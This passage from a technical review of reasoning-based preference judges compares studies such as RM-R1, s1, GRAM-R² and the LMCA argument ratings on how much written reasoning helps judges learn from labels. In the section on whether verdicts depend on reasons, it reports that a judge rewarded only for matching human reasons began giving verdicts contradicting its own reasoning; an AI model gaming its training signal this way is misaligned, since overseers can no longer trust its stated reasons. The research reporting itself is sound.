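The second term can be large if the teacher learned from many people with tastes like the annotators'. If those people had different tastes, the term can be close to zero, and the traces will teach the student criteria that the annotators don't share.

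RM-R1's traces show how much information a teacher model can add. In the paper's main text, the teacher justifies a verdict it already knows, but the appendix describes a procedure that relies less on the label. Claude 3.7 Sonnet first judged each pair, apparently without seeing the label, since about 25% of its traces were wrong. Most of the mistakes were on harder chat prompts. OpenAI's o3 then received each wrong trace with the right answer and wrote a corrected version.

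The label therefore only confirmed Claude's own verdict on roughly 6,500 of the 8,700 pairs. Without any annotator, Claude could also have judged thousands of extra pairs to train the answer-only judge, and about three quarters of those verdicts would have been correct.

The labels could correct Claude's opinions only on the other 2,200 pairs. For these, o3 had to find a reason for a verdict already given, and its reason may not have been the annotator's. A judge that writes its own traces doesn't have o3's help, and may never produce a usable trace for the pairs on which it most needs correcting.

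Chen and colleagues illustrate what the student learns by comparing a 14-billion-parameter RM-R1 with a judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, on the question about sickle-cell symptoms. The second judge's evaluation praised a well-organised list, although some of the symptoms in it are not typical of the disease. RM-R1's evaluation put accuracy first and identified the errors. The researchers attribute its better criteria to knowledge acquired during distillation, but this is a single example that they chose themselves.

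Starting with teacher traces raised the RewardBench score by only 0.6 points over reinforcement learning alone. But these judges were trained on tens of thousands of labels. Teacher traces could help much more with 1,000 labels, because the student would have fewer chances to learn good criteria without them.

### 8,700 examples against 800,000

Chen and colleagues call their RM-R1 judges "remarkably data-efficient" because distillation used only 8,700 examples. They contrast this with the 800,000 examples behind the DeepSeek-distilled models, which are open models that DeepSeek trained to imitate the reasoning of its R1 model. Some versions of RM-R1 start from ordinary instruction-tuned Qwen models and learn from the 8,700 judging traces, while the others start from DeepSeek-distilled models and skip that stage.

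The two 32-billion-parameter versions score almost the same, averaging 81.2 and 81.5 over three benchmarks. The DeepSeek-distilled version scores 1.8 points higher at 14 billion parameters and 4.7 points lower at 7 billion. So a few thousand examples of judging can prepare a model for reinforcement learning about as well as a far larger set of general reasoning examples.

This comparison can't show whether reasoning reduces the number of preference labels a judge needs, because both versions reason. Both also use about 72,000 preference pairs, although the DeepSeek-distilled version uses all of them for reinforcement learning. The 800,000 figure refers to examples of reasoning, not preference labels. The smaller figure also excludes the instruction tuning that the Qwen models had already received.

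The two 32-billion-parameter versions nearly tie overall, but each does better on a different benchmark. The DeepSeek-distilled version leads by 4.8 points on RM-Bench, where many items depend on mathematics or code, and trails by 3.2 on RMB, which comes closer to measuring taste. Extra training in reasoning seems to have helped more with checking answers than with predicting what people like.

### A thousand examples can bring out an older ability

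The best-known evidence that a small set of traces can have a large effect comes from mathematics. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions with reasoning traces from a Gemini model. Its score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, rose from eight problems (26.7%) to fifteen (50.0%). Adding the word "Wait" whenever the model was about to stop made it think longer and raised the score to 56.7%. Training on the full pool of 59,000 examples gave no substantial gain over the selected 1,000.

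The researchers' automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the 1,000 traces in the set, s1K. A model is unlikely to learn much new mathematics from so few traces when almost half reach the wrong answer. But it can learn to work through a problem at length and check its steps, which lets it use mathematics that it learned in pretraining.

However, the choice of examples mattered a great deal. Models trained on 1,000 random examples, on the longest traces or on a set chosen only for variety did around 30% worse on AIME on average. To choose s1K, the researchers collected traces for all 59,000 questions. They then removed every question that either the Qwen model they were about to train or a second Qwen model could already solve. The final count therefore leaves out most of the data used in the selection, as does Think-J's count of 707 pairs.

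Larger sets can still help. A DeepSeek-distilled model of the same size, trained on 800,000 examples, scored 72.6% on AIME, although it also had a different teacher. *Z1* (2025) trained models on reasoning about code, and the average score was 53.1 with the full set of 107,000 examples, compared with 50.1 with a random 64,000. A carefully chosen thousand examples may be enough to bring out a habit of reasoning, but a model may still learn more from a larger set.

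*When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025) offers indirect evidence that the ability to benefit from longer reasoning depends on the starting model. The researchers removed two layers from a 7-billion-parameter model of the s1 family and then trained it on 10,000 examples, ten times as many as in s1K. The extra training only partly restored the ability. Removing layers can damage many other abilities too, so this doesn't show exactly what the missing layers contributed.

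Preference judges probably work in a similar way, up to a point. A small set of traces might teach a judge to apply what it already knows about correct or clear answers. But it has no comparable knowledge of the habits of a particular group of annotators, which it can learn only from their labels or something else they wrote.

If traces help a judge use its pretraining better, that is a real benefit of reasoning, but it doesn't mean the judge learns more from each label. When the starting models differ, even this benefit is hard to separate from the effect of the extra examples that one of them has already seen.

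### How many labels did GRAM-R² use?

Judges can also train on pairs that nobody has labelled. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) built a reasoning judge this way in *GRAM-R²* to reduce the need for expensive written explanations. They started with 40,500 preference pairs from HelpSteer3 and the annotators' written explanations. They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to take a pair and its label and explain in writing why the label is right.

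This model then wrote explanations for a million pairs that had labels but no reasons. It produced several candidates for each pair, and the researchers chose between them with a score that favours explanations specific to the pair. With $s$ for the prompt and responses, $l$ for the label and $z$ for the explanation, the score is

$$-\frac{\log P(z \mid s, l)}{\log P(z)}.$$

Suppose a specific explanation has a log-probability of −50 when the model is given the pair and −200 when it is not. Its score is −0.25. A stock phrase might have log-probabilities of −40 and −60, for a score of −0.67. The specific explanation scores higher even though the stock phrase is more probable in both cases.

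The researchers trained the judge, a Llama model with 3 or 8 billion parameters, on the million pairs and their new explanations. They then ran three rounds of self-training, each with 500,000 unlabelled pairs from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. In each round, the judge chose a verdict for every pair by majority vote over several attempts, and the researchers discarded the uncertain ones. The explanation model wrote a reason for each remaining verdict, and the researchers trained the judge again on the enlarged set. The last stage used HelpSteer3's human explanations directly.

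The recipe uses about 1.04 million labelled pairs and 1.5 million unlabelled ones. The figure of 40,500 counts only the pairs with human explanations, not all the labels the judge needed. The self-training rounds add no new facts about the annotators, because the verdicts come from the judge's own opinions, but they can still make the judge more consistent and give it more practice at reasoning.

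Wang, Mu and colleagues report the largest gains as the training set grew from zero to 1.5 million pairs. Those 1.5 million included all one million labelled pairs but only the first 500,000 unlabelled ones.

They also trained a scalar reward model and a generative model on the same labelled pairs, without this pipeline. On RM-Bench, the 8-billion-parameter GRAM-R² scored 85.7%, compared with 79.2% for the generative model and 76.0% for the scalar one. The paper's introduction reports leads of 6.9 and 10.1 points, which match GRAM-R²'s score after a vote over 16 attempts. The generative baseline appears to give only an answer, without reasoning. But GRAM-R² also had a larger model's explanations, human reasons and 1.5 million extra pairs, so its lead combines the effects of all these with the effect of reasoning.

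The extended version of *GRAM-R²* (2025) breaks the scores down by subject. The larger judge beat the generative baseline by 8.7 points in mathematics, 8.1 in code and 7.6 in safety, but only 1.2 in chat. The smaller judge led by 16.7 points in mathematics but only 2.1 in chat, and scored slightly below the baseline in safety. Despite all the extra data, neither judge gained much in chat, where personal taste probably matters most.

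After further training on 1,000 science and mathematics pairs, GRAM-R² beat a model trained on those pairs alone by 17.1 points. But GRAM-R² had already trained on more than two million other pairs. The 1,000 pairs also came from HelpSteer3, which had already been used to train the explanation model and, in the main recipe, the judge itself. The result shows that a well-prepared judge adapts quickly, but it doesn't show that reasoning makes 1,000 labels enough.

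### Correct verdicts for reasons people did not give

If teachers' traces carry information about human preferences, the reasons in them should resemble the reasons people give. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often the two match in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*. They used GPT-5 to split the human explanations in HelpSteer3 into separate reasons, and kept examples with three to seven reasons. Each model judge listed five reasons, and another model matched them to the human ones, using each reason at most once. Rationale consistency is the share of human reasons that the judge recovered, averaged over all examples.

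In one example, a user asked for advertisements of at most 100 characters for a game called Tips. Human experts comparing responses A and B gave four reasons, including that A exceeded the limit and never named the game. OpenAI's o3 chose B and gave three of the same four reasons. The smaller o3-mini also chose B but gave none of them. Its reasons included the emoji and B's heading, which described the ads as having fewer than 100 characters, but it did not count the characters.

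The best of the 19 models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. That figure understates how well it did, because a judge limited to five reasons can recover at most 71% of a list of seven, and a second human expert would not name exactly the same points as the first. Still, o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3 on this measure despite similar accuracy on the verdicts, so accuracy alone clearly doesn't show how well a model's reasons match the human ones.

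In *R-Align* (2026), Lai, Huang and colleagues used a less demanding test, checking whether a judge's explanation for a correct verdict included the main reason for it. On HelpSteer3, the explanations failed this check for 11.7% of correct verdicts from GPT-5 in its reasoning mode and 59.0% of those from RRM-32B, a specialised reasoning judge. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest failure rate at 5.6%, but it had an advantage because it also wrote the reference reasons and did the checking. It wrote the HelpSteer3 reasons by summarising human reviews, but for the paper's other two tests it made up a justification from the label, so those results measure agreement with Gemini more than with people.

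The same test included the two versions of RM-R1. Among correct verdicts, the explanation failed the check in 32.9% of cases for the version that learned from 8,700 judging traces and 50.7% for the DeepSeek-distilled version. Their accuracy was much closer, at 75.1% and 73.2%. These results are consistent with the teacher mainly passing on ways of explaining a verdict, but the traces may not be the only cause because the starting models also differ.

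### Training on the reasons

Both groups then trained one judge with a reward for good reasons and one without. In each study, the two judges started from the same model, were trained on the same pairs and wrote out their reasoning, so any difference came from the extra information in the reasons.

Wang, Liu and colleagues trained two judges. They rewarded one for correct verdicts alone. For the other, they multiplied that reward by a score for matching human reasons from HelpSteer3 and listing the matches early. Training on verdicts alone lowered rationale consistency from 0.25 to 0.21, while training with the reasons raised it to 0.37. On creative writing, which had different annotators, the judge trained with reasons reached 0.25, barely above the untrained model's 0.24.

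Ordinary training also made the reasoning more superficial. The share of reasons that praised one response without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%. With the reward for human reasons, such praise almost disappeared.

Training with human reasons improved accuracy on tests unlike the training data. Compared with ordinary training, a 14-billion-parameter judge gained 3.1 points on RM-Bench and 9.1 on JudgeBench, and a 30-billion-parameter judge gained 2.2 and 6.3. This is strong evidence that the same number of pairs can contain different amounts of useful information. During training, however, judges with and without the reasons received almost the same reward for correct verdicts, so the reasons did not make them noticeably better at predicting the labels they were trained on.

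Lai and colleagues found a similar pattern on held-out preferences. They trained Qwen3 models on RM-R1's data plus HelpSteer3, with a reference explanation from Gemini 3 Pro for every pair. They rewarded one version for any correct verdict, and the other only if its explanation also matched the reference. The last two columns give accuracy on a version of RewardBench 2 with two answers per prompt, and on PPE-Preference, another set of human preferences.

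| Judge | HelpSteer3 accuracy | Correct verdicts with the wrong reason, HelpSteer3 | RewardBench 2 accuracy | PPE-Preference accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 82.7% | 62.2% |
| 8B, trained on verdicts | 72.9% | 44.6% | 89.2% | 63.7% |
| 8B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 89.8% | 63.6% |
| 14B, untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 87.9% | 65.2% |
| 14B, trained on verdicts | 75.5% | 46.9% | 88.1% | 65.7% |
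| 14B, trained on verdicts and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 92.0% | 65.7% |

Training on reasons made the explanations much better, but on the two sets of human preferences it changed accuracy by less than a point compared with training on verdicts. These judges may already have learned most of what they could about the verdicts from tens of thousands of pairs, and disagreement between annotators limits how high the scores can go. Good reasons might make a bigger difference with only a few hundred pairs, but neither study tested that.

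Better reasons did help when the judges were used to train chatbots. In *R-Align*, chatbots trained with the reason-trained judges averaged 59.7 and 61.7 over eight tests, compared with 57.6 and 59.4 for those trained with ordinary judges. A developer might therefore want good reasons even if they don't reduce the number of labels a judge needs.

### Does the verdict depend on the reasons?

A judge can learn to write good reasons without using them to reach its verdict. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a judge only for matching human reasons, and not for its verdict, it began to give verdicts that contradicted its own reasoning. Training therefore has to reward both the reasoning and the verdict.

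The s1K result suggests that even faulty traces can be useful, at least in mathematics. But those traces were attempts at the right problem. Replacing them with traces from unrelated problems would be a stricter test of whether the content matters, because it would keep the length and style while removing the relevant reasoning.

The closest evidence for preferences comes from the distilled RM-R1 judge. After further training without reasoning, it had almost no lead over a judge that had never seen a trace. This result is evidence about the effect of writing a trace before the verdict, not the effect of the trace's content.

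## How much does reasoning help before any preference training, and on which judgements?

Many language models judge better when they write out their reasoning, even before anyone trains them on a preference dataset. So if a reasoning judge outperforms a non-reasoning one after preference training, it may have learned more from the preference pairs, or it may already have been better when training began. That initial advantage is useful, but it requires no labels, so it isn't evidence that reasoning helps a model learn more from each label.

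### Subtracting the head start

Telling the two explanations apart takes four accuracies, all from the same starting model on the same test. Write $R_0$ and $R_1$ for the model's accuracy with reasoning before and after training, and $A_0$ and $A_1$ for its accuracy without reasoning. The learning benefit of reasoning is

$$(R_1 - R_0) - (A_1 - A_0).$$

Statisticians call this a difference in differences. It is the reasoning judge's lead after training minus its lead before training, so a lead that training doesn't change gives a result of zero.

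The table uses invented figures. In every row, training takes the answer-only judge from 60% to 70%.

| Reasoning judge before training | Reasoning judge after training | Lead after training | Learning benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 78% | 8 points | +8 points |
| 68% | 78% | 8 points | 0 points |
| 73% | 78% | 8 points | −5 points |

Testing the judges only after training would show the same eight-point lead in each case. But the judge that started at 68% improved no more from training on the pairs than the judge it was compared with, and the one that started at 73% improved less.

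Gains measured in percentage points can mislead when accuracy is near its ceiling. Suppose disagreement among annotators caps accuracy at 80%. The reasoning judge, which goes from 73% to 78%, gains five of the seven points available to it, or 71%. The answer-only judge, which goes from 60% to 70%, gains ten of twenty, or 50%. The reasoning judge gains fewer points but a larger share of the possible gain, and neither measure is obviously the right one. It is safer to use a test on which all four accuracies stay well below the ceiling.

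Very low starting scores also make gains hard to interpret. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning on about 720,000 pairs of research papers to train reasoning judges to predict which paper in a pair would collect more citations. A judge gets credit only if it picks the right paper in both orders, so random guessing scores 25% and always choosing the first paper scores zero. The smallest judge, with 1.5 billion parameters, rose from 5.3% to 61.9%. The first 20 points of that gain only brought it up to the level of guessing, probably by teaching it to stop favouring one position and to give a usable verdict. An answer-only judge could learn that from the same pairs. The 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 judge improved from 69.7% to 82.7%, which is harder to explain this way. But both gains measure only $R_1 - R_0$, and we can't tell whether reasoning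 helped the model learn without the matching gain for an answer-only judge.

The measure is also noisy, because it combines the sampling errors of four scores. With 1,000 test pairs and accuracies near 70%, each score has a margin of error of about 2.8 points. If the four errors were independent, the learning benefit would have a margin of about 5.7 points. Testing all four judges on the same pairs should shrink this margin, since some of the errors cancel.

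Most published comparisons were not designed for this calculation. It requires two scores for the untrained model, but RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter starting model, for example, has only one on RewardBench.

### Ten points from switching reasoning on

Some newer language models let users switch reasoning on or off, so researchers can measure the head start from reasoning while keeping the weights the same. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025) did this in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, using three small Qwen3 models without further training. Each model judged the RewardBench pairs in both orders, once with reasoning off and once with it on. The table gives the accuracy in per cent for each mode and the ratio of computation with reasoning on to computation with it off.

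| Model | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 64.0 → 83.0 | 44.5 → 46.6 | 47.8 → 48.1 | 51.5 → 70.3 | 51.9 → 62.0 | 1.4 to 4.3 times |
| 1.7B | 86.5 → 93.0 | 46.6 → 60.1 | 71.6 → 71.7 | 65.8 → 86.9 | 67.6 → 77.9 | 1.3 to 2.9 times |
| 4B | 95.1 → 96.1 | 60.1 → 78.8 | 84.2 → 87.7 | 77.1 → 96.1 | 79.1 → 89.7 | 1.5 to 2.5 times |

Reasoning adds slightly more than ten points on average at every size. After training, RM-R1 and the best judge of Mahan and colleagues, using a single trace, led answer-only judges trained on the same pairs by at most half a point on RewardBench. The two reasoning judges probably started with a lead smaller than ten points, because they were trained from Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, older models without Qwen3's built-in reasoning mode. If their lead had been close to ten points, their learning benefit on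 this benchmark would be strongly negative, because the answer-only judges would have caught up during training.

Extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. Combining several quick verdicts from the 4-billion-parameter model took three times the computation and raised its average by only 0.9 points. Reasoning took 1.8 times the computation on average and raised it by 10.5 points. The multiples are this low because even a quick verdict requires the model to read the prompt and both responses. Reasoning would increase waiting time by a larger factor, since a model reads a prompt in parallel but writes one token at a time.

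Behind the steady average, the gains shift between categories as the models grow. On Chat, the gain falls from 19 points to one, because the largest model is already right 95% of the time without reasoning. On Chat Hard, it rises from two points to 19. The smallest model stays below 50% on Chat Hard even when it reasons, so it may lack the knowledge or skill that reasoning would draw on. Reasoning seems to help most on pairs that are within a model's reach but too hard for it to judge at a glance. (The paper's text says that Chat Hard consistently has the largest gains, but in its table another category gains more at every size.)

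Reasoning also made the 4-billion-parameter judge less sensitive to the order and length of the responses. When the responses were swapped, it kept the same verdict 91.3% of the time with reasoning and 83.4% without. When another model padded out the worse response, consistency was 83.5% with reasoning and 73.9% without. Preference training can teach a judge to ignore order and length, so an answer-only judge may use some of its labels learning to ignore them, which a reasoning judge already does better. On a small dataset, this initial advantage could be mistaken for better learning from each label.

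### Checking an answer and knowing the rules

The Reasoning category of RewardBench, which covers mathematics and code, gained 19 to 21 points at every size. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, found a similar pattern when they compared the two modes of Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2. Gains for the extra tokens were largest in mathematics and coding. Reasoning helped little on safety and knowledge questions, and sometimes lowered accuracy.

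Zhang and colleagues then read individual cases to see why. Reasoning helped when the judge had to verify something, such as the steps of a proof. It was redundant when the better response was obvious from surface features. It did harm when the judge widened the question to include irrelevant considerations. A preference judge could easily make that mistake, because almost any feature of an answer can be made to sound relevant.

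Reasoning is not enough on its own to judge safety. In the study by Jayarao and colleagues, it left the safety scores of the two smaller models almost unchanged and raised the largest model's by 3.5 points. A short written rubric explaining what counts as a proper refusal helped the two larger models much more. Without reasoning, the rubric raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's score from 71.6% to 84.5% and the 4-billion-parameter model's from 84.2% to 95.3%. Whether a refusal is too cautious depends on a policy that somebody chose, and a judge can't deduce that policy from reasoning alone.

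Labels can supply the same kind of information. The largest model scored 91.7% on safety with seven labelled pairs in its prompt and no reasoning, four points more than with reasoning and no labels. In the Reasoning category, the seven pairs added two points and reasoning added 19. So a few labels can help more than reasoning when the judgement depends mainly on what the annotators want, but far less when it requires checking an answer. The rubric result may be somewhat inflated, because the researchers wrote a separate rubric for each subset of the benchmark.

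Since reasoning often changes nothing, some researchers try to use it selectively. Zhang and colleagues train a router that decides whether each pair is worth the extra computation. The judge in *Reason Only When Needed*, by Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026), first gives several quick answers and reasons at length only if fewer than 80% of them agree. About 58% of the benchmark items met the 80% threshold and needed no long reasoning.

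But agreement is a weak guide to accuracy on preference pairs. A judge that picks at random between two responses will give the same answer on at least four of five attempts 37.5% of the time. A judge that always prefers the longer response will give the same answer every time. In both cases, the router would skip the reasoning that might have exposed the problem.

### Larger judges gain little on open-ended answers

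The two Qwen3 studies cover models with at most eight billion parameters. *Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) also tested larger models, on prompts that include an image. People compared pairs of responses on one criterion at a time, such as creativity, clarity or factual accuracy, and the models had to do the same. The test has 1,000 of these judgements on open-ended tasks, such as captions and stories, and 425 on tasks with a verifiable answer, such as mathematics and puzzles. The table shows average accuracy in per cent with the models' long reasoning off and on.

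| Judge | Open-ended tasks | Tasks with a verifiable answer |
|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1 → 61.0 | 62.0 → 65.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2 → 60.6 | 56.9 → 70.7 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4 → 65.1 | 71.4 → 69.8 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 73.9 |

Both small judges improved with reasoning. Three of the four judges gained more, or lost less, on verifiable tasks than on open-ended ones, while InternVL3.5-38B lost more on verifiable tasks. The two large judges lost 0.3 and 0.6 points on open-ended tasks. These losses are not evidence of harm, because a score from 1,000 judgements has a margin of error of about three points. But they suggest that any benefit for large judges on open-ended answers is small.

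For the verifiable tasks, Xiong and colleagues kept only pairs in which both responses were right or both were wrong, so a judge could not pick the better one by checking the final answer. It had to judge which response people thought was better argued. Qwen3-VL-8B's gain of almost 14 points on these pairs suggests that reasoning can help with more than finding the correct answer.

Some of the gain comes from judging each criterion separately. In many pairs, one response is better on one criterion and worse on another. Xiong and colleagues counted how often a judge got both of two conflicting criteria right, which a random guesser would do 25% of the time. On open-ended tasks, Qwen3-VL-8B did this 18% of the time without long reasoning and 37% with it. The 18% score is worse than guessing, which suggests that the judge tended to choose one overall winner and apply that verdict to every criterion.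 The 32-billion-parameter version scored 40% either way, so it already separated the criteria as well without long reasoning as with it.

This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning less well than the Qwen3 on-off studies do, for two reasons. First, although InternVL3.5 uses the same weights in both modes, the Qwen3-VL figures compare two separately trained versions, and the reasoning version had extra training. Second, under the standard prompt, every judge had to write a detailed justification before its verdict, so the results compare long reasoning with short reasoning rather than with none. The larger models may have gained so little from long reasoning because a short justification was already enough for them.

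### One trace can hide a slight preference

There is also evidence that reasoning before a verdict can make a judge worse. A language model assigns a probability to every verdict it could give, and these probabilities contain information that a single written verdict leaves out. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025) asked four models to rate responses from 1 to 9, then took either the most probable rating or the average of all nine, weighted by their probabilities.

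Suppose a judge that doesn't reason gives response A a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of an 8. It gives response B a 60% chance of a 7 and a 40% chance of a 6. The most probable rating is 7 for both, but the averages are 7.4 and 6.6, so the judge slightly prefers A. If it first writes an explanation and then gives each response a 7 with near certainty, both averages will be close to 7 and the preference will almost disappear.

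When GPT-4o wrote a brief explanation before rating each RewardBench response on its own, the average spread of its ratings fell from 0.103 to 0.039, on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers averaged the ratings, judges that wrote no explanation did better in 30 of 40 comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B rating responses one at a time, RewardBench accuracy was 79.3% without an explanation and 72.7% with one. The loss was largest in the Reasoning category, where one might expect reasoning to help most, with accuracy falling from 81.9% to 70.2%.

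When the judges only had to name the better response, explanations usually helped. When verdicts were determined by averaging over their probabilities, Llama was right 74.2% of the time with an explanation and 68.6% without one. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that a direct comparison is harder for small models, so the explanation helps more than the loss of information hurts.

Each mode therefore has its own best format. The table gives each model's highest RewardBench accuracy across three ways of asking for a verdict and two ways of reading it.

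| Judge | Best with a brief explanation | Best without |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.1% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 71.0% | 75.2% |

All four models did best without explanations. On MT-Bench, a second set of human judgements, explanations changed the scores of three models by no more than about half a point, while Prometheus did 3.2 points better without them.

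These results seem to contradict the ten-point gain from reasoning on the same benchmark, but the experiments differ in important ways. Wang, Zhang and Choi used models from 2024 and asked for a brief explanation, whereas Qwen3 was trained to write longer traces in its reasoning mode. The Qwen3 studies also compared the models' text verdicts. An answer-only Qwen3 judge might close some of the gap if researchers averaged over its probabilities instead.

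Using only one trace also causes part of the information loss. Sampling several traces and averaging their probabilities, as Feng and colleagues' successful judge does with its critiques, would recover some of the spread but take more compute.

How researchers read a model's verdict can change the head start that reasoning appears to give. When Llama had to name the better response, reasoning led by 10.0 points if the researchers took the most probable verdict, but by only 5.6 if they used the probabilities. Studies of whether reasoning helps learning should therefore read verdicts the same way before and after training, and preferably report both readings.

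### Preferences that are hard to put into words

A written trace can only mention reasons that the judge can put into words. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of people's shared preferences such reasons can capture. They collected real decisions about 2.8 million texts, including which stories readers voted for, which papers won prizes and which code a project accepted.

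For each kind of decision, they compared two predictors. One used only the results of automatic checks and a language model's scores for each text on written criteria, such as whether a story's rhythm holds up when read aloud. The other was a language model trained directly on the texts and the decisions. They measured both by AUC, the chance that a predictor ranks a randomly chosen preferred text above a randomly chosen rejected one (0.5 for guessing).

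For votes on short stories on Reddit, the written criteria reached 0.665 and the fully trained model 0.792. The share of the predictable preference that the criteria captured was

$$\frac{0.665-0.5}{0.792-0.5} \approx 57\%.$$

Adding more criteria would barely have helped, since the researchers estimated that an unlimited list would reach only 0.668. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64% of what was predictable about prizes, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations. For votes on Reddit jokes, they captured about 85%, more than the researchers expected. Even in mathematics and programming, the criteria missed up to about a quarter of what was predictable about preferences on some tasks.

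The division between verifiable and open-ended tasks is therefore too simple. There was no gap for curated "best of" lists of stories, although a story's quality is as open-ended as anything in these studies. In general, the written criteria captured the choices of a few expert curators better than the votes of a crowd.

If reasoning judges have the same limitation, they should do relatively badly at predicting a crowd's votes on fiction. But a reasoning judge has both responses in its context when it gives its verdict, not just a list of scores, so it can respond to qualities that aren't in its trace. The fully trained model also needed many labels to learn what the criteria missed, so with only a few hundred pairs, a judge that applied the describable 57% well might still do better.

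On some matters of taste, models judge poorly before they are trained on the task. In *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of professional designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, the best ready-made system agreed with the majority of five designers only 54.3% of the time. That system, a scorer trained on more than 640,000 human comparisons of AI images, did better than the general-purpose models prompted to act as judges. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports that leading models performed close to chance at judging research, and that giving them criteria did not by itself make them selective.

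Scientific taste can be easier to predict. In Tong and colleagues' citation test, GPT-5.4 in its reasoning mode scored 81.6% without any training on their pairs, almost as high as their best trained judge. A dataset like theirs leaves a strong model little room to improve by learning from labels. Designers' preferences may be better for measuring how much reasoning helps a model learn, because untrained judges do barely better than chance on them.

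## Could stopping time or checkpoint choice produce the difference?

A judge's accuracy changes throughout training, so any comparison depends partly on when the researchers stopped training each judge and which saved copy they tested. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* (2026), an answer-only judge was trained on a few hundred expert ratings, and its error on one test fell by 31% after a short run and by 52% after a longer one. A reasoning judge with a result between those two would have beaten the first version and lost to the second.

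### Rating arguments about philosophy

The ratings come from LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), a dataset that Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues introduced in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2025). Each item pairs a text arguing for a position with a critique of it. The topics include ethics, decision theory and AI safety, where nobody can look up the right conclusion but experts can often agree on whether an objection works. Experts score each critique from 0 to 1 on qualities such as clarity and correctness, and then give it an overall rating. One expert, Emery Cooper, rated 946 of the 951 rated critiques in the 2025 version. The dataset has since grown to 1,461 critiques, according to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress.

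One of the texts is a purported derivation of a moral conclusion from plain facts. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes that "Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline", and that all her beliefs are true. One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because the premise only reports a belief. Three experts rated this critique 0, 0 and 0.05, but Claude Opus 4 rated it 0.9. A better critique is that the second premise contains the moral claim, since calling all her beliefs true means endorsing her moral beliefs as well. The same experts rated this one between 0.95 and 1.

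To measure a judge's error, Cooper and colleagues compare every two critiques of the same text. Suppose the expert gives them overall ratings $h_i$ and $h_j$, with $h_i > h_j$. The judge's loss on that pair is

$$\text{loss} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the judge ranks } i \text{ above } j,\\ (h_i-h_j)/2 & \text{if the judge rates them equally,}\\ h_i-h_j & \text{if the judge ranks } j \text{ above } i. \end{cases}$$

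They average the losses within each text and then across texts. Reversing the two critiques of the Aunt Dahlia argument would add a full point to the loss on Cooper's ratings, while reversing two critiques rated 0.45 and 0.43 would add only 0.02. Random ratings gave an error of 0.173 on the 2025 version.

A rating carries more information than a two-way label, and using one main rater removes most of the disagreement that makes ordinary preference data noisy. A judge may therefore learn more from a few hundred of these ratings than from the same number of preference pairs.

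### One digit per critique

The newer study trained Qwen 3.6-27B and had it rate each critique with a single digit from 0 to 9. The final rating is the average of the possible digits, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. Wang, Zhang and Choi had used the same method with ratings from 1 to 9. The trained model writes no reasoning and always gives the same critique the same rating.

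They chose this format partly because LMCA contains mostly numerical ratings from experts, and teaching a judge to reason by imitation would have required good written reasoning traces. Writing an exemplary explanation takes an expert much more effort than rating someone else's critique.

Before training, the model's error was 0.1082 in this format and 8% lower, at 0.0997, when it reasoned first and the researchers averaged three attempts. For Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model, reasoning reduced the error by 23%, from 0.0651 to 0.0501. Cooper and colleagues also found small effects when they compared ten models with and without an extended reasoning mode. Six did better with it, three did worse and one stayed the same, and no error changed by more than 0.015. However, models could still write a short analysis with the mode off, so the test compares longer with shorter reasoning. Cooper and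 colleagues suspect that these modes help so little because developers train them mainly on mathematics and code.

For training, the researchers turned each expert rating into a target for all ten digits, with the most weight on those closest to the rating. Write $y$ for the rating on the digit scale, $\sigma$ for the width of the target and $p_k$ for the probability that the judge gives to digit $k$. The target $q_k$ follows a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve, and the loss is its cross-entropy with the judge's probabilities:

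$$q_k = \frac{e^{-(k-y)^2/2\sigma^2}}{\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{-(j-y)^2/2\sigma^2}}, \qquad L = -\sum_{k=0}^{9} q_k \ln p_k.$$

With a width of 1, for example, a rating of 6 gives a target of about 40% for the digit 6, 24% each for 5 and 7, and 5% each for 4 and 8. The penalty is small if the judge favours 5 and large if it favours 0. The target also penalises a judge that matches a rating of 5 by putting half its probability on 1 and half on 9, which a loss based only on the average would not do.

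### Three passes or twelve

In the main experiments, the researchers split the data into training and test sets in five ways and made three passes over each training set. The trained judge beat the untrained model on all five test sets and closed about half the gap to Opus 4.8, which reasoned before each rating. The five test sets come from the same dataset, so the results are not independent, but a lucky split is an unlikely explanation.

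The researchers then trained a judge for longer on the fourth split. The table shows its ranking error on the original critiques and on their Mandarin translations.

| Judge | Critiques in training | Passes | Error in English | Error in Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | none | none | 0.1106 | 0.0980 |
| Short run | 343 | 3 | 0.0758 | 0.0835 |
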